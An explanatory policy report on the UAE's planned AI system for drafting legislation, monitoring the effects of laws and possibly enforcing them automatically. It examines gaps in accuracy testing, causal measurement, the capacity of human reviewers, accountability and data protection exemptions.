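| Accuracy tests | Specialists will review drafts, and new uses of AI will go through a pilot stage | Test methods, error rates and the standard for release |
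| Access rights | Planned for federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027 | Who can see or change which data, and whether private lawyers qualify |
| Public access | Accessibility is a guiding principle | Whether the public will ever be able to use the system |
| Budget | Nothing | Total cost and contract values |

The missing accuracy tests matter most. Even a small test would help. Lawyers could plant 100 known conflicts in a copy of the database, then count how many the system finds and how many false conflicts it reports.

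PwC has published a little about the design in its marketing. PwC's *UAE Legal Services* lists, among past projects, a bilingual "dynamic knowledge base" of laws, rulings and procedures, with AI drafting. It claims that the system "reduces regulatory cycle times by 70%". PwC does not name the client, but the description closely matches the UAE project. If it is the same project, the present tense is misleading, because the government was still developing its system in November 2026.

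Other web pages give technical figures that none of the official texts supports. Primo Capital's *UAE Launches World's First AI-Powered Regulatory Intelligence Office* (2025), for example, reported four days after the Cabinet created the office that the AI models had been trained on more than 100,000 legal texts. It also described impact analysis across more than 20 sectors, a cut of about 50 percent in manual tasks and "24/7 autonomous decision-making for regulatory updates". It named no source for these claims. The claim about autonomous decisions contradicts the General Secretariat, which has said that human legislators will approve and issue the rules.

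## How would the system track the effects of laws and propose changes?

The government wants the system to track each law after it takes effect, detect problems and draft corrections. Officials have described these steps but do not appear to have published a method for determining whether a law caused the changes seen in the data.

### The planned loop

Officials announced the steps at different times:

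| Step | What would happen | Where the promise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate | The system estimates a rule's effects before the government issues it | General Secretariat, May 2025 (UAE Legislation) |
| Measure | The system tracks the "daily impact" of laws on people and the economy | Sheikh Mohammed, April 2025 (Dubai Media Office) |
| Detect | The system finds gaps and inconsistencies | Cabinet, April 2025 (Dubai Media Office) |
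| Propose | The system suggests amendments, and AI agents write drafts | White paper, January 2026 (UAE Legislation); Al Hammadi, November 2026 (Al Bayan) |
| Review | Specialists check the drafts | Al Hammadi, November 2026 (Al Bayan) |
| Decide | Human legislators approve and issue the rule | General Secretariat, May 2025 (UAE Legislation) |

The system would measure a new law against "defined metrics", according to Pinsent Masons' account of the white paper. Policymakers could then respond with "targeted guidance" or "local adjustments" to existing legislation. Guidance is the lighter option because it can correct how officials apply a rule without changing the rule. It is unclear whether "local" refers to one provision or one emirate.

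Suppose a ministry wants more people to start businesses and plans to cut a registration fee. The system would first estimate how many more firms would register. If few more registered after the cut, it might find that applicants were being held up by a separate safety permit. It could then propose guidance for the officials who issue the permit, or draft an amendment that abolishes it for low-risk firms.

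A simulation can easily calculate what each of last year's applicants would have saved under a lower fee. Predicting how many more people would apply is much harder, because that depends on how people react. According to Deloitte, New South Wales in Australia has a "Legislation Twin" that puts its laws into one machine-readable system. Such a tool can show which rules a reform would affect, but forecasting behaviour also requires good evidence from earlier reforms.

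### Automatic enforcement

According to UAE Legislation, the General Secretariat also promised in May 2025 that the system would be "immediately enforcing" laws through direct connections to government databases. The system would therefore act on individual people and companies as well as measure the effects of laws.

The account gives no example. In a mild version, a payment page would start charging a new fee on the day the fee changed. In a stronger version, the system would refuse to renew a company's licence because a database showed its insurance had lapsed. If the database was wrong, the company could lose its licence before any official looked at the case.

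Automatic enforcement would stop officials from quietly ignoring a rule for a friend, but a mistake in the code would also affect everyone. If a law required an inspection for firms with more than ten employees and a programmer wrote "ten or more", every firm with exactly ten could receive a fine on the same day.

The promise that humans will approve and issue regulations does not solve this problem, because enforcement begins after the legislators have finished. Al Hammadi's example of an AI-issued trade licence comes closer, because the applicant can object to a wrong decision, but an objection does little for a shop that must stay closed until it gets an answer.

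Officials may have scaled back the idea. The January 2026 release linked the digital twin to "enforcement and judicial application mechanisms", which could mean either enforcing laws or tracking their enforcement. In Al Bayan's report of the November 2026 speech, the system would follow the enforcement of legislation, which is the weaker claim.

Enforcing rules automatically could also make their effects harder to measure. If software blocked every application that broke a rule, the records would show perfect compliance whether or not the rule was sensible.

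### Why a change after a law may have another cause

Suppose the government cuts the registration fee from 1,000 to 700 dirhams for some kinds of firm but not others, and the numbers of new registrations are as follows:

| Firms | Year before the cut | Year after the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the fee cut | 10,000 | 11,200 | +12 percent |
| Not covered | 10,000 | 10,900 | +9 percent |

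After the cut, registrations rose by 12 percent among the covered firms and by 9 percent among firms that paid the old fee, perhaps because the economy was growing. If registrations in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the cut, it accounts for only the 3 percentage point difference, or 300 firms. The system would need data on both groups to make this comparison, which economists call "difference in differences".

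The estimate depends on that assumption, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier years. If registrations of the covered kinds of firm had already been growing 3 points faster every year, the cut probably had no effect.

The cut could also have affected the comparison group. Suppose 150 founders chose a covered type of firm instead of another type only because it had become cheaper. Without the cut, each group would have had 11,050 registrations. The whole gap would then come from people switching categories, and the cut would have added no new firms to the country's total.

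Even if the cut did nothing, chance would produce a gap of at least 3 points about one time in six with numbers this small, assuming that founders decide independently. Daily figures are far noisier. The covered group had about 40 registrations per working day before the cut, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about six, while a 3 percent effect would add only about one. Even with daily data, the system would need a long time to estimate the law's effect.

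Mistakes here would make the simulations less accurate. If the system recorded the full 12 percent as the effect of the first cut, it might predict the same gain from a similar cut elsewhere, and that prediction would be four times too high.

Many federal laws apply to everyone at once, so there may be no obvious comparison group. The government could create one by introducing a rule in stages. It already has some experience with trials through its Regulations Lab, which tests new technologies where existing law blocks them or no rules exist. According to Al Bayan, Al Hammadi said that self-driving vehicles had begun commercial operation after successful tests through the lab, and that a Cabinet decision to regulate them was being prepared. Such a trial can show whether a technology works under supervision, but the government would still need to measure the effects of the general rule once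 it is in force.

### Slow effects, missing effects and the choice of metrics

Some effects take years to appear. A lower fee may bring in many weak firms that close after three years, and a change to schooling may not affect wages for two decades. Measuring effects quickly favors laws whose benefits come early and whose costs come late.

Other effects never enter a government database. A permit service records the people who apply, but not those who read the form and gave up, or the evenings a shopkeeper spends on paperwork. Surveys could fill some of these gaps, and the plan to link public opinion to legislation might help, but people who complain online may differ a good deal from those who don't.

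The choice of metric can decide whether a law looks successful. The fee cut does well if judged by new registrations, but may do badly if judged by how many firms are still trading after three years. A ministry that knows its metric also has a reason to improve the number instead of what it is meant to measure. For example, it could shorten permit times by rejecting difficult applications quickly.

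Neither the official announcements nor the Pinsent Masons account specifies a metric, a method for determining whether a law caused a change, or a waiting period before the system evaluates a law. Al Hammadi's test of a law is its effect on quality of life, which is a reasonable aim, but someone would have to quantify it. The World Economic Forum's *The Regulatory Frontier* (2025), produced with the General Secretariat, mentions a forthcoming "Regulatory Future-Readiness Index". Judging by the name, the index would rate how well prepared regulators are rather than the effects of a particular law.

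Al Hammadi supervises the federal statistics centre as well as the General Secretariat, and Presight has partnered with the centre to build a national data and statistics platform. This should make it easier to connect the data. But the official and the company behind the system would also have a large part in producing the figures used to judge whether it works, so outside researchers would need access to the data to check those figures.

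### Who would decide?

Officially, people would decide whether to change a law under the white paper's Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop framework, which treats AI as an assistant to legislators. The framework is also supposed to keep the system's output consistent with the Constitution. In Davos in January 2026, Al Hammadi said that AI may inform decisions but that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet. She also promised due process and training for legislators who work with AI.

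This settles who signs, but a signature is a weak safeguard if the signer cannot judge the proposal. In the example above, a reviewer who saw only the 12 percent rise would think the fee cut had brought in 1,200 firms at a cost of about 1,800 dirhams each in lost fees. With the comparison group, the estimate becomes 300 firms at about 10,200 dirhams each. The reviewer might well support extending the cut in the first case and oppose it in the second. Reviewers would therefore need the draft, the data behind it, the comparison used, the uncertainty and the options the system rejected.

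Reviewers would also need time to check each draft. A team with 400 working hours a month can spend 20 hours on each of 20 drafts. If AI agents produced 100 drafts a month, the team would have four hours for each, and many reviewers would probably check the wording and trust the analysis. The pressure is likely to be greatest for Cabinet regulations and ministerial decisions, which are more numerous than federal laws. A second AI model could help check the drafts, but it might miss the same errors if it relied on the same data.

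The office could plant errors to test its reviewers as well as the software. A high approval rate alone wouldn't show whether the drafts were good or the reviewers hadn't read them closely.

It is less clear who would be responsible for mistakes. A columnist in Al Bayan asked in October 2026 who would review an algorithm's decision about someone's future, and who would be responsible if it was wrong. Answering "a human" settles this only partly, because a bad amendment could start with a ministry's faulty data, pass through a company's model and be missed by a tired specialist before a minister signed it. The authority that issues a rule can repeal it, but the official accounts do not cover who would compensate people harmed in the meantime.

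In a largely favourable commentary on Mondaq, the law firm BSA Law recommends a record of each approval, regular audits of models and data for bias, independent oversight, and a legal requirement for human review at every stage. The official announcements promise human oversight but do not mention an independent body.

### Criticism and support

Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the UAE seemed to want to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator". The government's reply is in effect the framework described above, which gives AI no power to enact anything. That is a good answer about formal authority, but whoever chooses the problem and writes the first draft has a lot of influence over the result, and the system would do both. Medaglia's description fits the November 2026 plan, which includes drafting agents, better than it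 did the original announcement.

Other researchers worried about the quality of the AI's output. Vincent Straub said of AI models, "We can't trust them." Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, said an AI could propose something that "makes sense to a machine" but would make no sense in a human society. Researchers also told the newspaper that users might not understand how the AI reached its conclusions, that its training data could bias it, and that it might not interpret laws as people do.

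AI models have become more reliable since then, and a specialist would probably notice a strange proposal. A plausible amendment that misidentifies the cause of a problem is more dangerous, and a better model cannot fully prevent this error if the data contain no suitable comparison.

Centralised power is a separate concern. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute said that the autocratic UAE has had an "easier time" with sweeping digitalisation than many democracies because it can move fast and experiment. He offered this as an explanation, but the same conditions also leave fewer outsiders able to stop a bad experiment. Mondaq's *The UAE's Legal System Enters a New Era* praises the UAE for putting the use of AI across the whole legislative process under one national authority, and expects ministers to learn quickly whether laws work. One office can apply the same standards everywhere,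 but a flaw in its methods would affect every ministry that relied on them.

Lawyers have raised the issue of legal stability. Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons expects more frequent changes to the law and closer real-time oversight by the authorities. She advises businesses to prepare and thinks early adopters will be better placed to manage the risk. That may be easier for a bank with a compliance department than for a family restaurant with a five-year lease. Frequent amendments would also weaken the monitoring, because if a rule changed every three months, nobody could measure the effect of any one version over a year.

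The government could limit the damage by collecting amendments and bringing them into force on one or two fixed dates a year, or by issuing guidance instead of amending a law whose text is sound. *Turbulent Times Call For Experimental Law* (Mathews, 2026) argues that legal experiments around the world build resilience in uncertain times, but an experiment needs a fixed period and a result, which constant adjustment does not provide.

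The best argument for the system is that governments usually do a poor job of tracking what their laws do. PwC Middle East, which has a commercial interest in the project, criticises the traditional habit of "regulate-and-forget", in which governments pass a rule and give little attention to its effects. A rough measurement can be better than none if officials know how rough it is. BSA Law adds that automatic checks could find conflicts between laws and that documented recommendations would be easier to audit. Legal experts quoted in *AI to suggest updates to UAE laws* (Barakat, 2025) said the plan would bring the public closer to the legal process. That seems more likely if the government publishes the system's findings, which it has not promised to do.

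### Does data protection law cover the system?

The General Secretariat has promised that the system will comply with the UAE's data protection laws, but the main federal one largely exempts the government. Article 2 of the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) excludes government data, government entities that control or process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws* (2024) also describes government entities and government data as outside the law's scope.

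This law places no duties on ministries, so a ministry could share personal records with the system without violating it. It is less clear whether the law would restrict a contractor such as Presight. The law covers companies, including those that the state partly owns, but its exclusion for "government data" might still apply to the records they handle, and its list of definitions does not explain the term.

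The exemption matters because monitoring would reuse data collected for other purposes. Article 5 bars organisations covered by the law from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, although they may reuse it for a similar purpose. Someone who gives an address to get a permit may not expect the government to use it to study or enforce a different law. Other rules may still protect some of the data, since health and credit information have their own legislation. Al Hammadi has also promised privacy safeguards for the system, but the government has not published them.

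The risk also depends on what the system does with the data. The system needs only counts of firms by type and date to estimate the effect of a fee cut, so officials could remove the names before analysis. Automatic enforcement requires data that identifies licence holders, because the system has to block a particular holder's licence.
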